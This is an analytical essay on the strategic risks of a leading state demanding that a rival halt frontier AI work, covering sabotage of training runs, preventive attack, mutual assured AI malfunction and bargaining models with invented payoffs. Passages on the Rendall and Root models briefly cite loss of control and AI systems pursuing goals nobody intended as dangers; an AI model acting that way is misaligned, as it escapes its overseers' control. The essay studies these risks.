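Sabotage becomes more attractive when the leader concentrates its work at a few sites and when the rival has given up hope of catching up. Threatening to damage the rival's AI industry in return may not deter the rival. Mueller compares the exchange to trading a rook for a queen, which a state that is losing the race might gladly do.

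Outsiders may never learn that sabotage has happened. Training runs also fail because of faulty chips and programming errors, and hackers who break into a laboratory may only want to steal. During a dispute over a demand, the leader could easily blame the rival for an accident.

### Early signs

| Response | What observers would probably see first | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse openly | Stockpiling; instructions to companies to prepare for sanctions | Routine caution in a trade dispute |
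| Comply in form only | Heavy power use at sites declared idle; delayed inspections | Protection of military or political secrets |
| Build its own supply | Orders to buy domestic chips; bulk purchases of chipmaking machines | Ordinary industrial policy |
| Press through chokepoints | New export licences and slower customs clearance for a few critical goods | Bargaining over tariffs |
| Sabotage | More break-ins at laboratories and their suppliers; unexplained failures | Espionage, criminals or faulty equipment |
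| Attack | Submarines leaving port; missile units dispersing; a call-up of reserves | Exercises or defensive precautions |

If Washington demanded that Beijing stop frontier work in late 2026, Beijing would most likely refuse openly, spend more on domestic chips and threaten to restrict minerals. China was already doing the last two, and it had seen Washington suspend a rule after China imposed rare earth controls. Beijing would be more likely to pretend to comply if the penalty were severe and the inspections weak. Some hacking of American laboratories is likely with or without a demand, so an analyst should look for a shift from theft to sabotage. A military attack is by far the least likely response, but it would do so much harm that it needs separate treatment.

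### Four variables that govern a preventive attack

A preventive attack is one that a state makes now because it expects to be in a worse position later. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked whether a race to AGI would give states reasons for such attacks. RAND later published a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

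A state is more likely to attack if it thinks the shift in power will be large and fast and will leave it exposed to a hostile rival. According to passages quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), the risk is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also think that whoever gets there first will stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a lagging state has time to catch up and less reason to use force. The evidence suggests that most Chinese leaders expect something closer to this slow spread.

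An attack on the leader is effective only if it stops or substantially delays the rival's relative decline. That depends on whether the leader could rebuild, whether copies of its models would survive, and how many sites the attacker would have to hit. To make attacks less effective, Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that AI development doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites.

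An attack uses up forces and risks retaliation and a wider war. These losses and risks differ greatly between methods. A bombing campaign against the United States would risk nuclear war, while a worm in a power station's software might never be traced to Beijing.

A rival's response depends partly on whether it thinks conflict is inevitable. A state that expects to live peacefully with a stronger neighbour has little reason to fight it now. Burdette and Demelash count coercion as well as armed conflict, so a rival would also have reason to act early if it expected the leader to make excessive coercive demands once it was stronger.

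The first three variables interact. In a hypothetical example, everything in dispute is again worth 1 per period and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose the rival expects the leader's progress to reduce the rival's share by 0.5 in every later period, a total discounted loss of 4.5. An attack with an even chance of preventing this loss permanently is worth 2.25. If success would only delay the loss by three periods, the attack is worth about 0.61.

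Suppose the attack carries a 10% chance of a nuclear war in which the rival would lose 20, an expected loss of 2.0. The rival would then attack only if it thought it could stop the leader permanently. If it expected to lose 0.1 per period by not attacking, instead of 0.5, even permanent success would not be worth the risk. Sabotage would probably work less well than an attack, but if it worked equally well and the rival lost only 0.1 by it, it would be worthwhile in all of these cases. This is a reason to worry more about small attacks than large ones.

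Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. They base these judgements on scenarios because there are no past AGI races to draw on, so an analyst can use them to rank the two risks but not to assign either a percentage.

The ranking makes the leader the more likely attacker. A state that has AGI knows that the technology works, may have new weapons and can see who is about to catch up. If it told its rival to stop, the rival would have to consider whether the demand was the last step before a strike. So a lagging rival might be dangerous more because it fears an attack than because it resents falling behind.

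### A threat of mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the fear of sabotage to keep the peace over superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction.

Under this arrangement, if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals disable its projects. They might begin with covert damage to training runs and go as far as physical attacks on data centres. Each state holds back because it expects this response. Hendrycks and colleagues think no major power could safely stand by, because a rival could use a superintelligence to dominate everyone else, and would endanger them if it lost control of it. They argue that sabotage is easy enough for the threat to exist already.

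A rival told to halt could use this idea against the leader by continuing its own programme and warning that it would disrupt the leader's projects if they went beyond some point. Three difficulties affect whether the leader should believe such a warning.

A rival that threatens to attack needs a recognisable point at which to act. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that there is one. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, and doubts that intelligence about another state's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the policy research institute IAPS, similarly notes that there is no discrete threshold and that the gap between the two sides is what matters. A rival could watch that gap grow for years without attacking ever being clearly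 better than waiting. If it waited too long, the leader might become able to block the attack.

**Hitting dispersed sites.** Mazarr, of RAND, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to trying to destroy an AI industry, but a weaker one to trying to disrupt a single training run, because a run needs a large cluster of chips and a great deal of electricity. After such a strike, though, the leader would still have its trained models, its researchers and most of its other chips, so the rival would have to strike repeatedly, and the leader would have more warning each time.

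**Nuclear retaliation.** An attack large enough to matter might start a nuclear war. Mueller thinks the American arsenal does much to discourage large strikes on American infrastructure, and that China's smaller arsenal gives it similar protection. He also thinks neither side could be sure how large an attack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. A cautious government might therefore avoid sabotage altogether, while a bolder one might attack and start a war it had not expected.

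Mazarr worries most that the arrangement would make both countries less secure even if nobody attacked. Each would study the other's laboratories for signs of a breakthrough and feel pressure to act on ambiguous evidence. He argues that Cold War deterrence worked because neither side could carry out a successful first strike, whereas mutual sabotage would make first strikes official policy.

His objections are convincing about large strikes but less so about small acts of sabotage, which states already commit against one another. He also assumes that progress will be gradual, though he accepts that leaders who believed otherwise might act on that belief. A sudden threshold would bring back much of the danger Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

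### Reasons for doubt and conditions for an attack

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, from October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of AI as the three dangers of a race. They give several reasons to doubt that fear of a rival's AI would lead to preventive war:

- Superintelligence is still a theoretical possibility, and policymakers without direct experience of it are likely to treat it as science fiction.
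- Cyberattacks might not be enough to eliminate a rival's programme.
- Both of the leading AI states have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless.

The first of these depends on disbelief, which could disappear quickly, while the other two depend on facts that change more slowly. Rendall and his colleagues also see disbelief as a mixed blessing, because a government that dismisses superintelligence may underestimate the danger of losing control of it.

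They think an attack would become more likely if the other side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war to reverse a shift in the balance of power, and they suggest that a state might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The comparison is limited because American aircraft had photographed the missiles in Cuba, and Washington could state exactly what it wanted removed. A Chinese leader who suspected an American breakthrough in AI would probably not have such clear evidence.

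The other condition is the situation in Taiwan, which Beijing claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race would add to the tensions there. American export controls may make them worse, because China already cannot buy the best chips made in Taiwan and so would lose less than the United States if fighting closed the factories. A demand to halt AI work would be especially risky during a Taiwan crisis, when both militaries might already be on alert. Mueller adds that AI sites could come under attack in a war over Taiwan even if AI played no part in starting it.

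AI also makes it harder for each side to judge its chances in a war. Nobody can count AI capability as they count missiles, and existing measurements are imprecise. One state might have broken into the other's systems before a confrontation without the victim knowing it was already weaker. Rendall and his colleagues warn that both sides could therefore enter a war expecting to do well. This is Fearon's problem of private information, and it could lead to war even if neither government intended a preventive attack.

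### Making an attack less worthwhile

The leader can influence the second and third of RAND's variables, effectiveness and cost, without asking the rival for anything. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States protect itself against disaster on the way to AGI, whichever route AI development takes. The strategy draws on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union. It has two main parts:

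- Make the American AI industry more resilient, so that an adversary gains less by attacking it.
- Develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled military capabilities as they appear, so that it is less tempted to use them.

Frelinger and Mueller's strategy relies on strong defences rather than on winning the race or restricting its pace. A leader that could survive its rival's advances would have less need to demand a halt, and the rival would have less reason to attack. The strategy would help less if the leader mainly feared that a hurried rival might lose control of its own AI, since the leader's defences would not make the rival's laboratories more careful.

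Resilience is also expensive. In his earlier chapter, Mueller notes that a state has to pay most of the costs of protection in advance, and that protecting some targets may achieve little if an adversary can hit others. Spreading chips across many sites would make them harder to destroy but could slow down training. Competing companies might not accept the delay unless the government required it or paid for it.

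Protection can also conflict with reassurance. The leader could leave its AI industry open to attack to show that it doesn't intend to exploit its lead, an idea that Mueller associates with Hendrycks and colleagues. A well-protected leader is less likely to be a target, but its rival loses a way to punish it for breaking a promise. Even so, Mueller thinks most resilience measures pose little or no threat to others, which makes them safer than building more weapons to deter attacks.

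### How a demand can raise the danger

A demand to halt AI work can move several of the four variables in the wrong direction at once. It suggests to the rival that the leader considers AI decisive, which can make the expected shift in power look larger. Because it is a coercive demand from a stronger state, it is also evidence that such demands will continue, and Burdette and Demelash's fourth variable concerns this expectation. If the leader backs the demand with force, the rival has to prepare for a strike it might not otherwise have feared.

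In 1941 Japan went to war rather than comply with American demands, a decision Mueller cites as a case of strategic desperation. That summer the United States froze Japanese assets and cut off most of Japan's oil, while insisting that Japan withdraw from China. The Japanese navy expected its oil reserves to last about two years at most, so it would grow weaker with every month of talks. Japan's leaders set a deadline for diplomacy and attacked Pearl Harbor in December, although many of them doubted that Japan could win a long war.

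A deadline can also give the rival an incentive to strike first. Mueller distinguishes preventive attacks, which a state makes because it would rather fight sooner than later, from preemptive attacks, which it makes to strike before an attack it expects. A leader that threatens to bomb data centres on a certain date tells its rival when to expect the attack. Mueller also notes that preemptive war may be legal, while preventive war usually is not, so a deadline backed by force could give the rival a legal argument for striking as well as a military reason.

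The danger depends on both the size of the demand and the credibility of the threat. Suppose the rival would lose 3 if the leader struck after the deadline and 2 if the rival struck first and blunted the attack. Its best choice changes with the other inputs, which are again invented:

| Loss from conceding | Chance that the leader strikes | Expected loss from waiting | Loss from striking first | Best choice for the rival |
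|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30% | 0.9 | 2.0 | Refuse and wait |
| 1.0 | 80% | 2.4 | 2.0 | Concede |
| 2.5 | 30% | 0.9 | 2.0 | Refuse and wait |
| 2.5 | 80% | 2.4 | 2.0 | Strike first |

If the rival believes the leader's threat, it will give in to a moderate demand but attack first over an extreme one. The leader can remove the danger of attack by demanding less, but not by making its threat more frightening, because the rival strikes first only when it takes the threat seriously.

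### When a demand does not raise the danger

Nuclear weapons change the last row of the table. Suppose a strike by either side carries a 10% chance of a nuclear war in which the rival would lose 20. The rival then expects to lose 4.0 by striking first. It also expects to lose 4.0 by waiting, given an 80% chance that the leader strikes and an expected loss of 5 if it does. The rival does better to concede and lose 2.5. But the leader would fear nuclear war too, so the rival would probably put the chance of a strike far below 80%. At 20%, it would expect to lose 1.0 by waiting, so it would refuse and wait. A deadline between nuclear states is therefore more likely to pass without result than to cause an attack, unless one side believes it can disarm the other. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to make that possible.

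The argument also fails if the demand gives the rival no new information. The Trump administration has openly said it wants global AI dominance. A Chinese government that already expects the United States to use any advantage it gains would learn little from another demand. It might learn more from a demand by a president who had previously shown restraint.

Chinese leaders also do better to stall if they expect to catch up by copying or by building their own chips. The same is true if they think AI will spread slowly enough to give them time to adapt. A threat of sanctions gives them no particular reason to attack before the deadline, since attacking wouldn't prevent the sanctions and would probably add to them.

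In 1941, American pressure would eventually have left Japan unable to fight, because its ships could not sail without oil. China's missiles, ships and nuclear forces, however, would still operate if it bought no more AI chips, and a government that expects to remain able to defend itself has less reason to fight now. China's position would be more like Japan's if the demand included inspections that exposed its nuclear forces, or if Beijing came to believe that an American lead would soon make those forces useless.

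Making a demand may be less dangerous than what the leader would do otherwise. If the leader has already decided to attack the rival's data centres, a demand at least gives the rival a way to avoid the strike. An analyst should compare the danger of the demand with the danger of the leader's alternatives. Racing ahead without saying anything, for example, could frighten the rival as much as a demand would.

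## Changing the demand so that the rival could accept it

A leader that expects a refusal may still get much of what it wants by changing the demand. In the bargaining models so far, a concession makes the leader stronger and the rival must accept the result. If the leader also gave up some of its own strength, the rival would have less to fear from conceding.

### Bargaining over power itself

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a state that is about to grow stronger doesn't give up some of that strength to avoid a preventive war. Such a state should be willing to scrap ships, pull back troops or abandon a weapons programme until its neighbour feels safe. When the state ahead in AI demands that a rival halt development, it is the rising state, because the rival's compliance would widen its lead.

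His model has two states and two periods. In each period one state proposes how to divide a territory and a stock of military resources, and the other accepts or goes to war. A state's share of the resources sets its chance of winning in the next period. The resources are worth nothing in themselves, and holding territory doesn't make a state stronger. Under these assumptions Chadefaux proves that war never happens, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. A state that has given up its weapons can't use them, so the other state doesn't have to trust a promise not to.

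In the river example, the rival fought because one concession would have raised the leader's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.9. Suppose the leader instead asks for 0.6 of the stock and disbands enough troops to keep its chance at 0.6. The rival keeps 0.4 for one period and can always get 0.3 per period by fighting later. Conceding is then worth at least 0.04 + 0.27 = 0.31, against 0.30 for fighting now, so the rival concedes.

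States have made such bargains. After the First World War the United States announced that it would build a navy "second to none", and its economy was already larger than Britain's. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 it accepted limits, as did Britain, Japan, France and Italy. The United States destroyed 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones to meet them. Chadefaux thinks states strike many such bargains tacitly, by never building what would alarm their neighbours, so the historical record understates how common they are.

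### Where the argument strains for AI

The solution depends on several conditions, and AI meets them only in part.

**States have to be able to give up the strength that a deal limits.** They can't give up knowledge or experience, but Chadefaux argues that these only multiply the value of material resources, so limiting those resources is enough. He suggests a formula in which power equals *M*^α × *I*^(1−α), where *M* stands for material capabilities and *I* for the rest. If chips are *M*, know-how is *I* and the two count equally, then the leader and its rival can both halve their chips without changing their relative strength. Equalizing their strength would take a much larger cut. A leader with seven times the chips and twice the know-how would have to give up about 93% of its chips while its rival kept all of its own.

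The formula fits AI less well than navies. A finished model is a form of know-how that its owner can copy without limit, and better methods reduce the number of chips needed for a given result. The two sides would also have to agree on how much know-how each has, but estimates of the gap between their models already range from 3% to several months.

The leader has to be able to give up its strength in small amounts. If it can only give up too much or too little, it either becomes the vulnerable side or fails to reassure its rival. Chadefaux's example of strength that can't be divided this way is a state's first nuclear weapon. Chips can be divided finely, but the ability to disarm a nuclear state, if AI ever provides it, might not be.

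**Strength has to be separate from wealth.** Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. AI chips serve both companies and armed forces, so a leading state that gives up chips also gives up income. When one resource provides both wealth and strength, he shows, war can return if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one does. The rising state won't make a large sacrifice now, and the more patient declining state would rather fight than keep declining. He suggests that autocratic leaders may be more patient than democratic ones, which would make a declining autocracy and a rising democracy the most dangerous pair. Beijing might see itself and Washington in roughly those roles, though Chadefaux warns against confidently inferring a state's patience from its type of government.

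Other states and domestic politics add to the difficulty. If the United States gave up compute to reassure China, it would also be weaker against Russia. Many Japanese officers and right-wing politicians saw the London naval agreement of 1930 as treason, and one man tried to kill the prime minister whose government had signed it. A later government may also rebuild what an earlier one gave up.

Uncertainty about the speed of progress is a smaller obstacle. Chadefaux (2009) reports in *Negotiating Power* that his result still holds when it is uncertain how fast each side will grow.

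### Five changes and the terms they affect

The leader can reduce the commitment problem, though it probably can't eliminate it. The rival refuses when *L* + *q* × δ × *D*/(1 − δ) exceeds *E*, so changing the demand helps if it lowers the immediate loss (*L*), the fall in the rival's later share (*D*) or the chance that the leader exploits the concession (*q*).

| Change | Term it lowers | What it costs the leader | Main way it can fail |
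|---|---|---|---|
| Bind both sides | *D* | Its own progress | Equal limits preserve an unequal starting point |
| Ask for small, reversible steps | *D*, one step at a time | Time and certainty | Harmless steps add up to a ruinous total |
| Pay for the loss | *L*, and *D* if the payment adds to the rival's strength | Money or technology | Payments stop once the rival has conceded |
| Share the benefits | *D* | Part of its commercial lead | The leader later cuts off access |
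| Pledge restraint | *q* | Freedom of action | The pledge doesn't hold a stronger leader or a new government |

Binding both sides to the halt can do the most to make the demand acceptable. In the main example, the rival gave up 0.1 of its later share under a one-sided halt, and the leader needed to threaten a penalty above 1.0. If the rival gave up only 0.02 under a shared halt, from losing the chance to catch up, a penalty of 0.28 would be enough.

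### When both sides would want to hold back

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two identical countries that each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one country will build AGI and get *A*, while the other gets a smaller amount, *B*. If only one country accelerates, the cautious one still has a chance *x*, below one half, of building AGI. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss *c*, which stands for accidents, misuse and war.

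Take invented values of 10 for *A*, 2 for *B* and 0.25 for *x*. The table gives one country's expected payoff.

| Its choice | *c* = 1, other holds back | *c* = 1, other accelerates | *c* = 3, other holds back | *c* = 3, other accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Accelerate | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

When the shared loss is 1, accelerating is better whatever the other country does. Both countries accelerate and get 5, although they would have got 6 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. When the shared loss is 3, holding back is the best response to a country that holds back, so mutual restraint can last. A race can also last, because accelerating is still the best response to a country that accelerates. Mutual restraint can last once the shared loss, *c*, exceeds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 2 here.

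A country that holds back while the other accelerates does worst in both halves of the table, because it faces the same danger as its rival and probably comes second. Fear of a disaster can therefore make a shared halt attractive without making a one-sided halt any easier to accept.

In a version with many rounds, AGI might arrive in any round, and the countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. With a shared loss of 1 and a 10% chance of AGI per round, both countries keep holding back if doing so earns each at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, the difference has to be at least 1. So a deal is easiest to keep while AGI looks distant, which is also when governments have the least reason to want one.

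Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues drop the assumption that the countries are equal in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). In their model, a leader and a rival each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause and make it safe, and one of them eventually wins. Racing raises a country's chance of winning, but if a racing country wins, there is a 15% chance of disaster for everyone. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A disaster is worth −*C*.

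Suppose the loser gets nothing, the technology is fairly predictable (the uncertainty measure σ is 0.1), and the leader would win 80% of the time if both made the same choice. Their formulas then give these thresholds:

- The leader prefers a shared pause to racing alone once *C* is above about 0.04.
- The rival prefers a shared pause to racing alone only if *C* is above about 3.1, meaning that a disaster would be about three times as bad as winning would be good.
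- The rival would pause while the leader raced only if *C* were above about 14.8.

The rival is harder to persuade because a shared pause leaves it with a 20% chance, and racing alone would improve that chance. It would have to be nearly five times as afraid to accept a one-sided demand as to accept a shared pause.

In the model, the leader is sometimes worried enough to pause alone while the rival keeps racing, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning the race, this happens only for values of *C* just below 3.1. If the leader has a 90% chance, it happens for values from about 1 to 3.7. A leader that is far ahead may therefore be willing to pause and still be right to worry that its rival would race.

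Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a bleaker game between the United States and China. Cooperation would give both the most economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other. The rivalry gets worse when he adds AGI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play or the option of striking first. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, find that repeated play can support restraint. Conditions for cooperation may appear in Root's games once he includes dangers that accumulate, such as misuse and AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended.

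In all of these models, cooperation depends on how bad the countries think a disaster would be. The models take this as an input, so none of them shows that governments are frightened enough to cooperate. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear is rising. Their evidence is mainly open letters, American polls and government steps from 2023 and 2024, including the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain. It is little guide to the views of Xi, or of a president who has called the danger a hoax. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of the seven researchers also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

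Each government also has to know that its rival shares its fear. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, a government that expects its rival to accelerate will do the same no matter how worried it is. They conclude that each side needs a way to check on the other.

The refusal rule can include this fear as a benefit of halting. Suppose the rival would lose 10 in a disaster. If it halts alone, the leader's work continues and the chance of disaster falls by only one percentage point. That benefit is worth 0.1, so the leader still has to threaten a loss of 0.9. If both halt and the chance falls by five points, the benefit is 0.5, more than the 0.28 the rival loses by halting, so it would agree without any threat. These numbers are invented, but any rival that thinks most of the danger comes from the leader's laboratories would benefit more from a joint halt than from halting alone.

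### Equal limits and unequal starting points

A lagging state may see a shared halt as a way of keeping it behind. The Washington treaty openly kept Japan behind, allowing it three-fifths of the battleship tonnage of the United States or Britain. Japan accepted partly because the other two promised not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific, which made its smaller fleet safer near home. But many in its navy resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave. If a ratio doesn't change as the lagging state grows, that state may eventually abandon it.

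Two proposals from 2025 would affect a lagging China very differently, although each sets the same limits for everyone. In November, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would track AI chips to enforce the limits. The agreement would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, well below what leading laboratories in both countries had already used, and stop research that could lead to superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI.

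China would be one of the leaders of such a coalition, and the United States could no longer get further ahead. But China would have to stop at its current position, with weaker models and a seventh of the compute. It would also have to accept the monitoring that lagging states have most reason to fear. As with any shared halt, *D* would depend on whether Beijing expected to catch up.

In March 2025 Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposed a much higher ceiling, 10^27 operations, in his essay *Keep the Future Human*. Few if any models were known to have used that much when he wrote. American companies would reach this ceiling first, and Chinese companies could keep working until they did too. *D* might be close to zero or even negative for the rival.

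The leader would lose much of its lead under the higher ceiling, which makes it harder to win support for the ceiling in Washington. The ceiling is also easier to get round, because a company with better methods can do more with the same number of operations. If research continued, the leader could move ahead again without exceeding the ceiling.

The leader could instead offer unequal limits that favour the rival, such as a freeze on its own largest data centres while China's could grow to an agreed size. This comes closest to what Chadefaux recommends. It would require a sacrifice and be politically difficult, and a leader might refuse even if it feared an accident, because it worried about what China would do with its added strength.

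### Small, reversible steps

A series of two-month halts lets the rival restart if the leader breaks its word. But the leader can't be certain the halt will last, because the rival chooses whether to renew it. The leader also has to keep its own promises to have the halt renewed.

Steps that are easy to reverse may not last. In July 1914 the French prime minister ordered troops to pull back ten kilometres along the German border, to show that France wouldn't strike first. General Joffre later had the order reversed.

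The larger danger is for the rival. China might agree to six two-month halts in a row, each time because the last one had done little harm. If the United States kept working, China would end the year as far behind as after a single twelve-month halt. No single halt would have been worth risking a crisis to refuse, as with the small concessions in Fearon's model. A rival that expects this may refuse the first halt.

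The leader could limit the total in advance. The agreement might let the rival restart, or require the leader to stop as well, once the gap between their best models reached nine months. *D* would then have a ceiling that didn't depend on the leader's goodwill. The weak point is measuring the gap. Both governments would have to accept the same test, and companies could hold back their best models to influence the score.

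The order of the steps matters as well. China could move chips into sealed storage on its own soil before anyone discussed surrendering them, much as North Korea kept its reactor during the freeze of the 1990s. Inspectors could count chips before they examined computations. The Baruch Plan, by contrast, put the steps most dangerous to the Soviet Union first.

### Paying for the loss and sharing the benefits

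A payment lowers *L*. In the main example, a payment of 0.1 would cover the profits that Chinese companies lose by stopping, but the rival would still face a future loss of 0.9. The leader could in principle pay for that too, but it would have to pay in advance, and the rival could then take the money and restart.

Giving the rival some form of strength in return lowers *D* directly. In 1769 Russia won a string of victories over the Ottoman Empire, and Austria's foreign minister said his country could not sit by. Russia looked for something to give Austria, and in 1772 the two joined Prussia in taking land from Poland. According to Chadefaux, this restored the balance of future strength as well as of present territory.

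For AI, compensating the rival with strength might mean giving it access to chipmaking machines, or to chips that are good at running models and poor at training them. The leader would then lose part of the advantage its export controls protect. The precedent is also ugly, because reassuring Austria harmed the Poles. If Washington secured a Chinese halt by weakening its support for Taiwan, the Taiwanese would be in a similar position.

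Sharing the benefits of AI makes coming second less bad. In the example from Abraham and colleagues, if the winner must give the other country 2.5 of its 10, they end with 7.5 and 4.5, and the shared loss needed to make mutual restraint stable falls from 2 to 0.75. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, cutting the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the rival's threshold for a shared pause from about 3.1 to 1.9.

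The leader could share finished products, such as medicines, at little risk. Sharing models would do more for China's economy but would also let Chinese companies learn from them, which Washington already complains about. Either way, the rival would depend on the leader's goodwill. If American companies ran the models on American computers, Washington could end access in an afternoon, perhaps during an unrelated dispute. Sharing therefore lowers *D* only to the extent that the rival expects it to continue.

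A joint institution might make sharing harder to undo. France had reason to fear German recovery after 1945, and in 1951 the two countries and their partners put coal and steel under a common High Authority. Unlike the Treaty of Versailles, this arrangement let Germany keep growing, while giving France early warning if German industry turned towards rearmament. The authority could impose fines but had no physical means of collecting them, and Chadefaux notes that it had commercial aims too. The example gives some reason to think the design could work, but less reason to think rivals would agree to it, because the members were on the same side of the Cold War.

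### A pledge of restraint

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could convince other states that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They aim to avert preventive war and don't discuss demands to halt AI development. But a rival that believed such a pledge would also lose less by agreeing to halt.

In the example of the nuclear-armed rival, a 10% chance that the leader could disarm it and take the rest made the loss from conceding 0.96. That was more than the 0.8 it would lose under sanctions, so it refused. If a pledge halved the chance of being disarmed, the loss from conceding would fall to about 0.75 and the rival would concede. The pledge would not protect the rival in smaller disputes, so the United States could respect China's survival and still use its lead to press China in trade talks or over Taiwan.

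Patell and Guest describe two obstacles. A promise that restrains the United States today may not restrain it after AI has made the country far stronger, when it would gain more and lose less by breaking the promise. The people deciding whether to keep the promise will also be replaced, or will change their minds once dominance is within reach.

In their formal model, only the United States knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, and other states may attack if they expect the worst. Spending money to show good faith doesn't reassure them, because an aggressive United States would spend it too, to avoid being attacked before it was ready. A pledge reassures them if the United States would lose more by breaking it than it would gain by exploiting its advantage. Ordinary damage to its reputation is probably too small a loss, because American voters may not punish a president for breaking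 a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments would have little hold over a state that had become more powerful than they were.

They suggest several measures that the United States could take soon:

- write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer wants its AI to behave
- appoint officials with a record of restraint
- tighten Congress's oversight of secret weapons programmes and covert action

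They think none of these would be enough alone, but several together might be. They also warn that new rules for AI weapons could lead other governments to think such weapons are close.

The stronger proposals would give the United States something to lose if it broke its pledge not to attack a rival. It could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked, the host could seize or destroy them. But powerful AI might make the United States so rich that losing the chips no longer mattered, or let it take them back by force. Other possibilities are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and systems that automatically disable American assets after an American first strike.

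Patell and Guest compare the automatic penalty with the Iran nuclear deal, under which United Nations sanctions on Iran returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The deal had no comparable automatic penalty for the United States, which left in 2018. A rival that remembered this would want automatic penalties to apply to both sides.

A rival would also have to check that the United States had no secret models and had not removed the safeguards from the ones it declared. The United States would then face the same problem that its demands for inspections create for the rival, because Chinese experts would be looking for hidden American data centres. Proposed locks built into AI chips might help by ruling out certain uses, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the locks could take several years to develop. Patell and Guest also say that a country like the United States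 seems very unlikely to give up so much of its sovereignty today.

They are more hopeful about an uncertain rival. If Beijing doubts that AI will be decisive or that Washington would abuse it, a modest improvement in trust could be enough. They add that the pledge may need to hold only until the other side catches up. A demand to halt makes this harder because a rival can't catch up while it is stopped, so the pledge would have to last through both the halt and the rival's recovery afterward.

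### What the leader wants from the demand

The changes reinforce one another. In the main example, a shared halt lowers the required penalty to 0.28, and a pledge that the rival half believes lowers it further, to 0.19. An advance payment of 0.1 would bring it to 0.09. A leader that made all three changes could get the rival to agree with a threat less than a tenth as large as the original.

But the leader would be getting a different agreement. The one-sided halt moves 0.1 of everything in dispute from the rival to the leader in every later period, while the shared halt moves 0.02. A leader that fears an accident gives up little that it wanted, since a shared halt stops hurried work in both countries. A leader that wants to stay ahead loses most of its reason for making the demand. Analysts and the rival can therefore use the leader's response to these changes to judge its purpose. Beijing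 would learn more from an offer that limits the leader's own laboratories than from a promise of good intentions.
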